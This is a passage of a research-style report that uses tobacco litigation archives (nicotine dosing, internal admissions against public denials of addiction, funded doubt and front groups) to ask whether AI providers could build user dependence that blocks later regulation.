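# Could AI providers build dependence that blocks later restriction? Evidence from tobacco and other litigation archives

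## What would it mean for dependence to block a restriction, and what are litigation archives?

Governments usually regulate a consumer product only after it has spread. Good evidence of harm arrives years or decades after people start using it. By then some users cannot easily stop, employers have arranged work around the product, and public revenue or jobs may depend on it. A limit that would have caused little disruption at the start would now cause a lot, or is so unpopular that few politicians want to propose it. The question is whether companies that provide artificial intelligence (AI), in chatbots, companion apps or workplace assistants, could bring about that situation, intentionally or not.

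Tobacco is the obvious precedent because lawsuits forced cigarette makers to open their internal files. Cases against opioid makers and social media companies have since made similar documents public. A litigation archive is a public collection of such documents, which outsiders can use to compare what a company knew with what it told the public. It is harder to tell whether users' dependence held back a law, and the answer depends partly on what "dependence" means.

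### Dependence and ordinary usefulness

Dependence here means that losing a product would leave a person or organisation much worse off than never having had it. Suppose a user's wellbeing is N if she never had the product, H while she has it, and L soon after she loses it. The product's usefulness to her is H − N. Her withdrawal cost, the one-off harm or loss a dependent user suffers when a product goes away, is N − L.

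A household whose dishwasher breaks for good goes back to washing by hand, as it did before it had the machine. L is therefore about equal to N, and there is no dependence, however much the family liked the dishwasher. A long-time smoker may get little from a cigarette beyond relief from craving. For that smoker, H − N is small or negative, while N − L is large for some weeks after quitting. A diabetic who lost access to insulin would be no worse off than one who never had it, so insulin's whole value counts as usefulness under this definition, even though people say that diabetics "depend" on it.

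Four kinds of dependence matter in this report. The first is compulsive use, which continues even though the user wants to cut down or no longer enjoys it. For example, a man resolves every night to put his phone away at eleven but is still scrolling at one. The second is attachment, an emotional bond with a product, shown by distress at separation from it, as when a child cannot sleep without one particular toy rabbit and refuses an identical replacement. The third is deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a tool has done it for some time. For example, a driver who once knew her own town cannot cross it without satellite navigation after using it for ten years.

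Operational dependence is an organisation's inability to keep working if a supplier or tool goes away. For example, a restaurant may be unable to seat or charge customers when its booking and payment system fails. This differs from a switching cost, which is the burden of moving from one supplier to another. The restaurant might be able to change suppliers in an afternoon but still be unable to open without any such system. High switching costs protect a company from its competitors, while the difficulty of doing without a product altogether can protect that product from legal restriction, whoever supplies it.

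Heavy use doesn't prove any of these kinds of dependence. Someone who spends six hours a day on email may be happy to do so, have no emotional attachment to it, and manage well by telephone instead. Evidence of dependence has to come from other sources: failed attempts to cut down, distress when a service closes, a comparison of current and earlier tests of unaided performance, or what happened to an organisation during an outage.

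### Four routes to a blocked restriction

A restriction is any legal limit on a product, such as a design rule, an age limit or a ban. Dependence could block or delay a restriction in several ways.

Suddenly taking a product away from dependent people can harm them, at least for a time, and they are often the people the law should protect. This is a legitimate reason for caution, but it bears more on how and how quickly to restrict a product than on whether to restrict it. Governments can phase a rule in, exempt existing users, or pay for treatment. Purdue Pharma (2025), the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, said that under its bankruptcy plan a successor company would supply millions of doses of addiction treatment and overdose-reversal medicine at no profit.

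Users may also mobilise against a restriction. It burdens present users, who know they are affected and can vote, while its benefits often go to people who have not yet started using the product and do not know that they would have. Companies can pay for, organise or imitate such protests, which makes them hard for an observer to interpret. The protests then become part of the companies' political cover, meaning the people, institutions and arguments that make opposing a restriction respectable or safe for politicians. Angry letters to a legislator are evidence of dependence only to the extent that users would have written them unprompted.

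Governments may acquire a state stake, meaning an interest in the product's continued sale through revenue, jobs, investment or use. More than 40 countries had a state tobacco monopoly when *Fighting Tobacco Smoking* appeared in 2009, so citizens who sued the manufacturer would in effect have been suing their government. A penalty can also create a stake. The Texas Lawbook reported that Texas collected $430.7 million in tobacco settlement money in 2025 and expects hundreds of millions a year for decades. Those payments give the state a reason to want cigarette companies to stay solvent, though they do not show that Texas has treated them leniently.

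Finally, lawmakers may exempt the product from rules that apply to other products. The World Health Organization's *The Tobacco Industry Documents* (2002), a manual for people who search the companies' papers, observed that a chocolate bar carried a full list of ingredients but a cigarette pack did not, and that authorities screened additives in food and medicine but not in tobacco. Once such an exemption exists, manufacturers, shops and regulators plan on it lasting, and anyone who wants the product treated like others has to argue for a change.

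Of these routes, only the one that runs through the pain of withdrawal requires dependent users. A government can come to rely on revenue from a product that people could easily give up, and a well-funded lobby can win an exemption for such a product. To say that dependence blocked a restriction, one has to show that users were dependent, that their dependence made the restriction more burdensome or increased opposition to it, and that lawmakers held back for this reason and not because of scientific doubt or industry pressure.

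Dependence can also hurt a company by weakening its defence in court. In a 1980 document that the World Health Organization manual reproduces, an executive of the Tobacco Institute, the American industry's trade association, called addiction the most potent weapon an opposing lawyer could have in a lung cancer case, because it undid the defence that smokers chose freely.

### How the archives came about

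During discovery, a stage of American lawsuits, each side can demand the other's internal documents, and a judge settles disputes over what must be handed over. Several US states used discovery against cigarette makers, starting in 1994 when Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers. Multinational Monitor's *Meet the Tobacco Papers* explains that this claim was new because the injured party was the state, so the companies could not argue that the smoker had known the risks.

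A leak came first, on 12 May 1994, when Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), received a box of about 4,000 pages from an anonymous sender called "Mr. Butts". Brown & Williamson, the cigarette maker whose papers had leaked, sued to have the disputed material removed from the university's library and lost, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library. The company also released about 4,000 more pages to counter the leak. Glantz (2021) recalled in *Tobacco documents* that these filled gaps in the first box and made the story worse for the company.

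Most of the early papers came from Minnesota's case. The state demanded documents in more than a dozen categories, including nicotine research, marketing, the psychology of smokers, and the destruction of secret files. In 1995 the court ordered a depository near the Minneapolis airport to hold the documents the parties produced. The tobacco companies withheld millions of pages under attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential. The courts rejected many of these privilege claims as an attempt to hide evidence of crime and fraud.

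The two sides settled on 8 May 1998, just before the case went to the jury. Documents from discovery normally stay with the parties, but Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, made publication a condition of the deal. Later that year 46 other states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which also required the companies to put their documents on public websites and, until 2010, to add new ones from later American cases.

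The Justice Department sued the main cigarette companies in 1999 under a civil racketeering law (U.S. Department of Justice, *Court Issues Order Requiring Cigarette Companies to Post Corrective Statements*). In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies and ordered them to keep publishing documents from smoking and health litigation. Her order expired on 1 September 2021, and the Minnesota depository closed to the public. The university's own copy remains open, and just after the closure it held 15,022,505 tobacco documents, or 92.6 million pages (Tasker, 2021, *Tobacco Document Depository Closes, but Access Remains Open at UCSF*).

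### What the collections hold

The UCSF library now has more than 26 million documents on the tobacco, opioid, drug, chemical, food and fossil fuel industries (Tasker, *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review*). The tobacco papers include laboratory reports, marketing plans, invoices and copies of cheques to consultants. Recent additions include millions of documents from Juul, the e-cigarette company. The library's list of collections has no heading for social media, so documents on that industry have to come from court files.

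UCSF and Johns Hopkins University opened the opioid archive in March 2021 with emails, memos, presentations, sales reports, budgets and audits (UCSF, 2021). It passed six million documents in 2025. They cover drug makers, the pharmacy chain Walgreens and the consultancy McKinsey, among others. One release of papers from the manufacturer Mallinckrodt added 1.4 million documents, and about four million from another manufacturer, Endo, are still to be added.

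Purdue and its owners, the Sackler family, must publish more than 30 million documents under a settlement that took effect on 1 May 2026, according to *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid Settlement* (California Attorney General, 2026). That is more than the whole UCSF library held at the end of 2025. *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement, by the numbers* (Mulvihill, 2026) reports that the two universities will maintain the documents. Unusually, the release will include privileged documents.

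### Gaps and slant in the papers

Some of the record no longer exists. One handwritten note from the Minnesota case, printed in Multinational Monitor, contains instructions to ship documents to Cologne and to destroy letters after acting on them. In 2004 Judge Kessler fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because employees had failed to preserve emails, and barred testimony from at least 11 witnesses. However, she refused to presume that the missing emails would have hurt the company, according to *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2004), a case note by the law firm K&L Gates. Researchers tend to be less cautious. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* treats its findings as a probable understatement because companies destroyed files. That is a reasonable guess about the direction of the error, but nobody can measure its size.

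Litigation archives also have gaps because employees were careful about what they put in writing. In April 1984 an in-house newsletter at R.J. Reynolds warned staff that a subpoena could reach even a draft in a desk drawer. Employees who took the advice wrote less, and more carefully, so the absence of a damning memo from later years is weak evidence of innocence.

Other papers exist but remain closed. When the Minnesota depository shut, it held about 851 boxes of privileged documents that neither the public nor its own staff had ever been able to read. In *USA v. PHILIP MORRIS USA, et al* (Friedman, 2021), the judge who had to decide what to do with them listed destruction among the options. The archives also lack papers from companies that nobody sued, so *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* could not trace the historical interests of Imperial Tobacco,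 Japan Tobacco International or Swedish Match. The record also has fewer documents from later years. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* found Philip Morris papers on the company's efforts to understand addiction only up to 2006.

The documents are also a selected sample, because plaintiffs' lawyers chose what to ask for and then which papers to show a jury. *Role of Confidential Industry Documents* (1999), a law review article on the Minnesota case, describes reading through material on tobacco beetles to find a few "gems". Minnesota used only about 2,000 documents at trial, out of some six million that became public in 1998. The most quotable lines tend to come from that small set, and they are a poor guide to what a typical employee thought. A full archive lets researchers look for dull or contrary memos as well, though their choice of search terms also affects what they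 find. Where the public has only the exhibits that lawyers attached to a filing, nobody outside the case can look for such memos.

Even a complete and honest file would show what a company intended without necessarily showing whether it worked. A 1977 British American Tobacco paper proposed that advertising should reassure smokers about their habit. This is good evidence of what the company wanted, but weak evidence that its advertisements kept any smoker from quitting. The same holds for lobbying. Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013), in *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence … Clearing the Smoke*, trace how companies coordinated what they told a scientific committee, but state that the written record alone could not show that their presentations changed the outcome.

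Companies sometimes estimated effects themselves. A Philip Morris specialist wrote in 1987 that tax-driven price rises in 1982–83 had made two million adults quit and kept 600,000 teenagers from starting. He had professional reasons to get the number right, and perhaps also to alarm his colleagues about taxes. Testing such a claim requires sales figures, smoking surveys and comparisons between places with different laws.

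A document's legal standing affects how much it proves. A complaint contains allegations that the other side may later disprove, and an archive preserves them whether or not they were true. The UCSF library, for instance, holds court papers from a 2025 case in which a plaintiff alleged that Merck's Gardasil vaccine could cause autoimmune disorders, but their presence there is no evidence that it does. A settlement is not a finding either. Minnesota's ended without any determination of guilt, and the companies said they settled because they could not get a fair trial in the state, according to MPR News' *10 years ago today* (2008). Judge Kessler's 2006 ruling carries more weight because she heard both sides' evidence before finding that the companies had deceived the public for more than 50 years.

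## How did cigarette makers build dependence on nicotine and deny it?

The deception that Judge Kessler found was partly about why people keep smoking. For decades cigarette makers compared smoking to ordinary pleasures and habits, while some of their own scientists and lawyers wrote about nicotine as an addictive drug.

### How a cigarette creates the need for another

When a smoker inhales, nicotine passes from the lungs into the blood and reaches the brain within seconds. It attaches to receptors there and triggers the release of dopamine, a signalling chemical that makes a person more likely to repeat what they just did. The speed matters because the reward arrives while the smoker is still holding the cigarette. At ten puffs a cigarette, someone who smokes 20 a day gets this reward about 200 times a day.

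The brain gradually adapts to nicotine. When nicotine levels fall, the smoker becomes irritable and restless and has trouble concentrating. Another cigarette relieves these withdrawal symptoms, which earlier cigarettes caused.

An ashtray, a beer or the company of friends who smoke can also set off craving without any new dose of nicotine, according to research reviewed in *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*.

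### Controlling the dose

Manufacturers could have removed nicotine from cigarettes. According to the chronology in *The Role of Nicotine in Cigarette Design*, inventors patented ways to remove it from tobacco in 1929 and 1935, and an American Tobacco Company document from December 1935 described removal by heat or chemicals as "quite possible".

The companies studied how much nicotine to deliver. In 1963 a Brown & Williamson researcher told an official at its parent company, British American Tobacco (BAT), that sales patterns suggested nicotine level was probably linked to consumer acceptance. Multinational Monitor's *Smoking Guns II* quotes the researcher as adding that a genetic programme was in progress to obtain "any level of nicotine desired".

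In a confidential memo dated 14 April 1972, Claude Teague, assistant director of research at R.J. Reynolds, described the tobacco industry as a specialised branch of the pharmaceutical business that sold "attractive dosage forms of nicotine" (Teague, 1972, *Research Planning Memorandum on the Nature of the Tobacco Business*). A cigarette held about 20 milligrams of nicotine, but only about 1.3 milligrams reached the smoke. That amount seemed to satisfy the typical smoker, so Teague treated it as a rough target for new products. He wanted research on how the body absorbs and eliminates nicotine so that the company could set the dose more precisely. He warned that a company that gave in to its critics and removed nicotine would eventually liquidate its own business.

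Teague's proposal does not show what the factories produced. Kessler's 2006 judgment, which followed a nine-month trial, is better evidence of that. Her 2012 opinion in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al.* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia) summarised her findings that the companies designed cigarettes to provide enough nicotine "to create and sustain addiction" and repeatedly and publicly denied it.

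Kessler's summary lists the methods. Makers blended different leaves and used reconstituted tobacco, a sheet made from stems and scraps to which they could add other substances. They considered how much nicotine would reach the smoker when choosing filters, papers and burn accelerants. They also used additives such as ammonia to control the acidity of the smoke. Less acidic smoke carries more of its nicotine in a form that evaporates and crosses membranes easily, though it is less certain how much this adds to the total a smoker absorbs. The public notices that Kessler later ordered gave a simpler reason for the ammonia, that it made the cigarette taste less harsh.

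Ventilated filters have small holes that let in air and dilute each puff. A laboratory machine taking puffs of a fixed size therefore records low tar and nicotine, and the company can sell the brand as "light". Smokers adjust to the diluted smoke by puffing more often, inhaling more deeply, holding the smoke in longer, smoking more cigarettes or covering the holes with their fingers or lips. The companies knew about this behaviour, which researchers call compensation, and concealed what they knew.

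On appeal, the companies compared light cigarettes to low-fat cookies, arguing that consuming more of either obviously cancels the advantage. The judges rejected the comparison in a 2009 ruling, excerpted in Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*. They said that smokers compensate largely subconsciously and can take in more nicotine without smoking more cigarettes. They relied on the companies' own papers, which described a smoker adjusting his puffs to meet an hourly and daily nicotine requirement.

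Light brands also gave worried smokers an alternative to quitting. Kessler found that the companies made false statements about these brands to reassure smokers and discourage them from quitting. However, she saw too little proof of the government's charge that the companies had intentionally kept safer cigarettes off the market, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

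The industry defended the presence of nicotine in cigarettes by saying it contributed to flavour. *Nicotine and addiction* (1995), an analysis in the medical journal JAMA of papers from Brown & Williamson and BAT, found that employees of the two companies studied and discussed nicotine's pharmacology between 1962 and 1984, but found little sign of research into its taste. Most of the papers were leaked, so flavour studies could have existed elsewhere. Even so, if the companies had valued nicotine for its taste, the papers would probably contain more evidence that they had studied it.

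### Why the companies wanted teenagers

In the 1972 memo, Teague recognised that a product designed to satisfy dependent smokers has little to offer people who have never smoked. Beginners have no craving to relieve, he wrote, and often find their first cigarettes unpleasant until they develop a tolerance for nicotine. They start for psychological reasons, such as imitating someone they admire, fitting in, being daring or having something to do with their hands. R.J. Reynolds therefore had to sell the same product to two groups with different motives. Teague also acknowledged that the industry had deliberately played down nicotine's role, which left non-smokers with little idea of what it might do for them.

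Most smokers started as minors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported in 1996 that 82% of adult smokers had tried a cigarette before turning 18, and more than half were already smoking regularly by then. Justice O'Connor (2000) repeated these figures in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation*, the Supreme Court opinion that denied the agency authority over tobacco. The FDA also cited data suggesting that people who do not start in childhood or adolescence are unlikely ever to start.

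The 82% figure means that an industry losing customers to death and quitting had to replace them largely with people too young to buy its product legally. Because the figure comes from adults' smoking histories, it does not give the chance that a teenager who tries one cigarette will become dependent, or prove that everyone kept away from cigarettes until 18 would never have smoked.

In a February 1973 memo on new brands for the youth market, Teague called these young customers "pre-smokers" and "learners". He complained that the company was unfairly constrained from promoting cigarettes to them directly, and argued that its long-term survival depended on winning its share of them, according to SourceWatch's *Research planning memorandum on some thoughts about new brands of cigarettes*. An R.J. Reynolds presentation predicted that people then aged 14 to 24 would account for a key share of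 cigarette sales for at least 25 years. Philip Morris already had 38% of that age group and Brown & Williamson 21%, and the presenter expected brand loyalty to keep both companies growing as their smokers aged.

Competitors also watched the teenage market. A Lorillard executive wrote in 1978 that "the base of our business is the high school student", and a 1979 Philip Morris memo put Marlboro's share among smokers aged 17 and under at more than half, as Multinational Monitor reports. Documents about market share show that companies competed for teenagers who already smoked, but not how many of those teenagers would never have smoked without the marketing. Teague's interest in "pre-smokers" is better evidence of an intent to recruit new smokers.

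### What they wrote in private

The idea that cigarettes are a way of selling a drug existed in the industry at least nine years before Teague wrote it down. On 17 July 1963 Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, drafted a plan for responding to the US Surgeon General's coming report on smoking. In the extracts published in Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, he wrote that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was therefore "in the business of selling nicotine".

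The rest of the memo is more mixed than its famous lines suggest. Yeaman listed lung cancer and other diseases among the effects of smoking, but he was assuming what the Surgeon General's committee would say. The passage is therefore weaker than the confession about cancer that readers often see in it. He did not qualify his sentence on addiction in this way. He also urged the industry to pay for large-scale research into the causes of lung cancer, and thought his company would have a moral obligation to share a promising filter with its competitors.

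Yeaman's legal advice shows why addiction was an awkward subject for cigarette makers. With one exception, they had won every case that reached judgment by arguing that smokers had accepted the risk. Yeaman thought a voluntary warning on the pack would secure that defence in future cases. The warning he drafted said that excessive use might injure the health of "susceptible persons". It did not mention addiction, which would have raised the question of whether a smoker who knew the risk was still free to avoid it.

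Scientists at other companies reached similar views. SourceWatch's *Electromyographic Studies of Muscle Relaxation in Smokers* quotes Raymond Fagan of Philip Morris, who wrote in November 1972 that the reaction of an inveterate smoker "is like that of any drug addict". Fagan introduced this as what the evidence "sounds like at the moment", so it was a provisional judgement and not company policy.

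Cigarette makers' language about addiction became more guarded over time. *Nicotine and addiction* found that officials at Brown & Williamson and BAT wrote explicitly about addiction in the early part of the period, and that they believed throughout that nicotine explained tobacco use. A transcript of Teague's 1972 memo shows that it originally described nicotine as "known" to be habit-forming, and that someone changed "known" to "alleged".

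*Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), a companion article in JAMA, found that lawyers also steered company scientists away from particular lines of research. It argues that a company that really doubted nicotine was addictive would have had no reason to fear new findings. That goes a little too far, since even an honest company might worry about how a jury would interpret an ambiguous experiment. Yeaman's and Fagan's own words are stronger evidence of what people inside the companies believed.

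### What they said in public

In 1982 the Tobacco Institute issued a press release comparing attachment to smoking with attachment to things such as tennis, jogging, candy, rock music and hamburgers. In a 1988 release, it claimed that nobody had been able to show that giving up smoking felt any different from the frustration of giving up any other desired habit. As late as 1997, Philip Morris's chief executive testified that if cigarettes were behaviourally addictive, they were much more like Gummi Bears, which he disliked going without but was not addicted to. The appeal judges quoted all three statements when they upheld Kessler's finding of fraud.

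The best-known denial came on 14 April 1994, when the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath to a committee of the House of Representatives. *Tobacco Under Oath*, by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, reproduces the exchange in which Congressman Ron Wyden asked them in turn about nicotine and one after another replied that he believed it was not addictive. They included Thomas Sandefur of Brown & Williamson, whose general counsel had written 31 years earlier that nicotine was addictive. James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds answered more carefully, saying that cigarettes did not meet "the classic definitions of addiction" because there is "no intoxication."

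### The fight over the word "addiction"

Mars and Ling (2008) traced the scientific history of Johnston's definition through committee reports, interviews and trial transcripts. In 1957 the World Health Organization (WHO) distinguished between "addiction" and "habituation". Addiction involved intoxication, an overpowering desire for the drug, a tendency to increase the dose, and harm to society as well as the user. Habituation involved a desire but no compulsion. The distinction had a practical purpose, since addictive drugs came under international controls while habit-forming ones needed only national rules and warnings.

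The Surgeon General's advisory committee copied these definitions into its 1964 report and classed smoking as a habituation. Committee member Maurice Seevers, a pharmacologist who consulted for the American Tobacco Company, had pressed for them. He gave up the consultancy while he served on the committee, but the company's correspondence shows that he wanted it back afterwards. Two years before the report, he had described the two terms as "beyond salvage". Charles LeMaistre, a surviving member of the committee, recalled in 2006 that his colleagues considered smoking addictive but agreed with Seevers that they could not depart from the WHO's classification. The WHO dropped the distinction in 1964 and adopted the single term "dependence".

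Mars and Ling treat this evidence of industry influence as suggestive but inconclusive, with good reason. Seevers had told the Surgeon General's office about his consultancy, and the American Cancer Society had nominated him. There is also another plausible explanation for why the committee called smoking a habituation rather than an addiction. Psychiatrists at the time associated addiction with serious personality defects, and 42% of Americans smoked, including several members of the committee. Few people wanted to apply the label to so many apparently normal adults. The committee added that calling smoking a habituation did not imply that it was easy to stop.

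Companies still used the report in court despite that reservation. Their defence depended on the claim that smokers freely chose to continue and that failing to quit was a matter of will. Mars and Ling compared the testimony of eight expert witnesses, four employed by tobacco companies and four appearing for plaintiffs. The companies' witnesses resisted calling smoking an addiction, and two explicitly used the 1964 definition, years after the Surgeon General's 1988 report had declared nicotine addictive. Sharon Boyse, a psychologist who worked for BAT and later Brown & Williamson, said that dieters find it very hard to give up cakes and chocolate, but nobody calls them addicts.

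The appeal court rejected the defence that the companies' denials were opinions about disputed terms, because industry representatives had also testified that nicotine did not cause "dependence", the word the WHO had adopted to replace those terms. Some of the witnesses may have believed what they said. The judges also accepted Kessler's conclusion that the companies wanted people to think that quitting smoking was not much harder than giving up an everyday habit.

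### The reversal

Liggett, one of the smaller companies, admitted in March 1997 that smoking was addictive. In October 1997 Philip Morris conceded to a Senate committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions", but still insisted that a proper definition should include intoxication. On 13 October 1999 it publicly declared smoking addictive, with a statement on its website about the weight of the evidence. When critics complained that the statement described other people's opinion, the company confirmed in 2000 that it shared that opinion.

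No scientific discovery explains the timing of the October 1999 announcement. Richard Carchman, a former Philip Morris research executive who testified for the company, was asked what had changed between 1994 and 2000 in the science on whether smoking is addictive. He answered, "Nothing." But the federal government had filed its racketeering suit three weeks before the announcement, and the court could order only measures that would prevent future violations. Philip Morris argued that a company whose website acknowledged addiction would not commit the same fraud again. It also hoped that smokers who had read such warnings would find it harder to sue.

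The companies' witnesses also changed their position. Donald DeBethizy of R.J. Reynolds denied in 1997 that nicotine was addictive, but in 2000 he testified that it was addictive by the definition in common use. The plaintiffs' four experts did not change their view. The sample is only eight people, and Mars and Ling chose defence witnesses who were company employees, so the pattern may not hold for outside academics who testified for the industry.

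In 2006 Judge Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the companies had known internally that nicotine was an addictive drug and had misled the public about it for several decades. She wrote that no defendant yet accepted the Surgeon General's definition of addiction, and that none acknowledged that quitting is hard because of addiction and not simply because of a lack of will. The appeal court upheld these findings in 2009, but the judges noted that they might not have reached all the same conclusions and that the law required them to defer to the trial judge on facts.

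She ordered the companies to publish corrections, including the statement "It's not easy to quit." After years of appeals, the notices ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018 (American Lung Association, *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*), more than half a century after Yeaman's memo.

### Drug, person and setting

While Philip Morris was telling the public that smoking was addictive, its scientists were privately developing a more complicated explanation of why people smoke. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a 2018 study in PLoS Medicine, reconstructed that explanation from 153 company documents. In February 2000, Philip Morris assembled a group of pharmacologists and psychologists to work out why people start, continue and stop smoking, partly to guide changes to its products. The group concluded that nicotine was "not the sole determinant of smoking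 behavior" and that a smoker's ability to handle stress, circle of friends and stage of smoking also mattered.

In 2005, a later group described smoking as the result of interactions between the product (nicotine, other compounds and the sensations of smoking), the person (genes, personality, health and social position) and the environment (prices, regulations, culture and the information available to smokers). The group thought that costs, smoking restrictions and anti-smoking advertising helped explain why California had fewer smokers than other states. It thought these factors might also partly explain a sharp rise in "chippers", people who smoke a few cigarettes on most days for years without becoming physically dependent. Company scientists estimated that chippers made up as many as a quarter of all smokers.

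This account calls for caution. A cigarette company had an obvious interest in believing that nicotine was only part of the problem, and in the 1990s its internal papers on nicotine closely matched its courtroom position. Another group at the company concluded in 2005 that nicotine by itself could cause dependence in between 2% and 50% of users, a range too wide to settle much. The 2018 study infers that nicotine was not the main driver of compulsive use for the remaining 50% to 98%, but some of those people may not have been compulsive users at all.

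The general conclusion has better support than that estimate. Independent research on cues supports it, as does the limited success of nicotine patches and gum, which supply the drug without the cigarette. The company's scientists were also advising on product development, where a wrong theory would have cost money. By the mid-2000s, their view no longer suited the company's public message. Philip Morris had begun to present nicotine as so addictive that smokers who could not quit needed new, supposedly safer products. A theory that gave prices, advertising and smoking bans a large role was instead an argument for stricter regulation.

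If dependence on a drug comes partly from the person and the setting, a company can strengthen it without changing the drug, for example by making the product cheaper, easier to get or harder to avoid among friends. A company that sells a social media feed or a chatbot can do the same, and it may have more control than a cigarette maker because its software determines both what the user gets and many of the prompts to come back. A product may therefore cause dependence even if it contains no drug.

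The tobacco papers do not show that a product without nicotine will cause dependence. Nicotine was present in every case that Philip Morris's scientists studied, and their models cannot show how strong the other influences would have been without it. Chippers are another reason for caution, since these smokers used an addictive drug for years and could still stop when they wanted.

The argument over how to define addiction could easily recur with AI products. Almost no software would qualify if addiction requires intoxication, but even Gummi Bears would if it covers anything people dislike giving up. It is more useful to ask about AI users what cigarette companies knew about their own customers: how often people who try to stop fail, how they feel when they do stop, and whether they use more of a weaker version to make up for it.

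## How did tobacco companies build political cover?

Denying addiction helped cigarette makers in court, but politicians who opposed smoking restrictions needed a more credible source to cite than the manufacturers. For half a century, the companies paid scientists, organised smokers, and worked with shopkeepers, unions and civil liberties campaigners. Some of these allies had their own reasons to oppose restrictions, but others would not have existed without the companies' money.

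### Paying for doubt

On 15 December 1953 the heads of five cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, two studies linking smoking to lung cancer had made them fear for the industry's survival. They hired Hill & Knowlton, which Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* describes as already the most influential public relations firm in the country. A memo from the firm nine days later called the cancer link "a serious problem of public relations".

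The tobacco companies agreed not to compete on safety. The 2009 appeal ruling quotes a planning memo under which no company would claim that a filter, extra length or anything else made its brand less likely to cause "you-know-what". A company that advertised a safer cigarette would have implied that other brands were dangerous.

On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers across the country. In it they said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and promised to pay for research by independent scientists. By then they had documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke, according to the Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a 2010 brief that summarises Judge Kessler's findings.

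Over four decades the companies gave the Tobacco Institute more than $600 million. They paid for research through another joint body, the Council for Tobacco Research, and through special accounts. Company lawyers directed some of these programmes towards favourable results, which the companies then cited without saying who had paid. The companies also set up the Center for Indoor Air Research, whose papers on secondhand smoke did not disclose the center's connection to the industry. Philip Morris and BAT funded Indoor Air International, which presented itself as a learned society. The law firm Covington & Burling ran the organisation and handled its bills, so that no invoice led directly to a cigarette maker.

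The companies used similar methods outside medicine. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* examines reports that the International Advertising Association issued with J. J. Boddewyn in 1983 and 1986. Boddewyn did not disclose his ties to the industry in the reports. He also agreed to testify before a parliamentary committee for New Zealand's Tobacco Institute, for $10,000 plus travel.

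In a 1972 memo that SourceWatch reproduces from Kessler's opinion, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute described a strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The Department of Justice quotes a senior Philip Morris executive who explained that uncertainty would give smokers "a psychological crutch" for continuing. Doubt could therefore reassure politicians and also give smokers who found it hard to quit a reason not to try.

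The strategy's success is harder to judge. The fraud laws Kessler applied punish a scheme whether or not it succeeds, so she did not need to find that any particular smoker or legislator had believed the companies. Her judgment is strong evidence of deception but much weaker evidence of how long that deception delayed legislation.

Thomas Bliley, a congressman from Virginia, helped carry out "sand in the gears", a Philip Morris plan to slow down the US Environmental Protection Agency through political and administrative tactics. Landman and Glantz (2009) estimate that the plan delayed the agency's risk assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992. The estimate depends on when the agency would otherwise have finished.

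The 1998 settlement dissolved the Tobacco Institute and the two research bodies, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts.

### Influence on the Institute of Medicine

By then Philip Morris was also trying to take part in official science. In 1999 the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, how to assess products that might be less harmful than ordinary cigarettes. Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013) used about 1,000 industry documents and 80 files from the academies to reconstruct what followed.

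Philip Morris hired a lobbying firm to find a way into the process. The firm suggested either creating a parallel panel with a well-known scientific organisation or approaching the committee through existing contacts. Philip Morris then wrote to offer its expertise, and the institute's study director, who wanted to hear from industry, invited three manufacturers to contribute.

Philip Morris sent six speakers, after its lawyers and executives had vetted their presentations. One speaker cited an unpublished paper by a longtime industry consultant who claimed that low-tar cigarettes had substantially reduced lung cancer risk. When the committee asked for a copy, the company did not provide one. A few months before the final report came out, Philip Morris invited nine committee members to apply for research grants.

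*Clearing the Smoke*, which the institute published in February 2001, included two recommendations that resembled Philip Morris's proposals. With an agency's approval, a company could advertise reduced exposure to toxic chemicals before long-term studies of disease were complete. Companies could also sell new products without prior approval if they made no health claims and did not expect the products to be more harmful than existing ones. A Philip Morris vice president wrote that the principles "appear to track so well with our position".

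Congress partly adopted the second idea in 2009, when it gave the FDA authority over tobacco. For a limited period, companies could sell products that they reported as "substantially equivalent" to older ones unless the agency stopped them. By June 2012 they had submitted 3,303 such applications and none for a new tobacco product. The FDA had not acted on any of them by that November.

Tan and colleagues state that the documents alone do not prove that this apparently successful lobbying caused the institute's conclusions, and that the institute might have reached them anyway. The FDA had asked about less harmful products that companies might sell, so the committee was unlikely to recommend making cigarettes unattractive. The committee also set stricter early tests than Philip Morris had proposed. The company wanted regulators to consider only the risk to each smoker, but the committee insisted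 on counting effects on the whole population, including people who might otherwise have quit. John Slade, a physician who specialised in addiction, had sent the committee a point-by-point rebuttal of the companies' answers.

Philip Morris was pleased with the report. This shows that the two sides agreed on some points, but not that the company had changed anyone's mind. The committee's successive drafts, or its members' recollections, would be better evidence of whether it had.

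### Organising smokers

Companies also needed ordinary people to object to restrictions. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023) describes smokers' rights groups as networks that the industry could mobilise quickly. Many were front groups, which present themselves as independent although an industry created or funds them.

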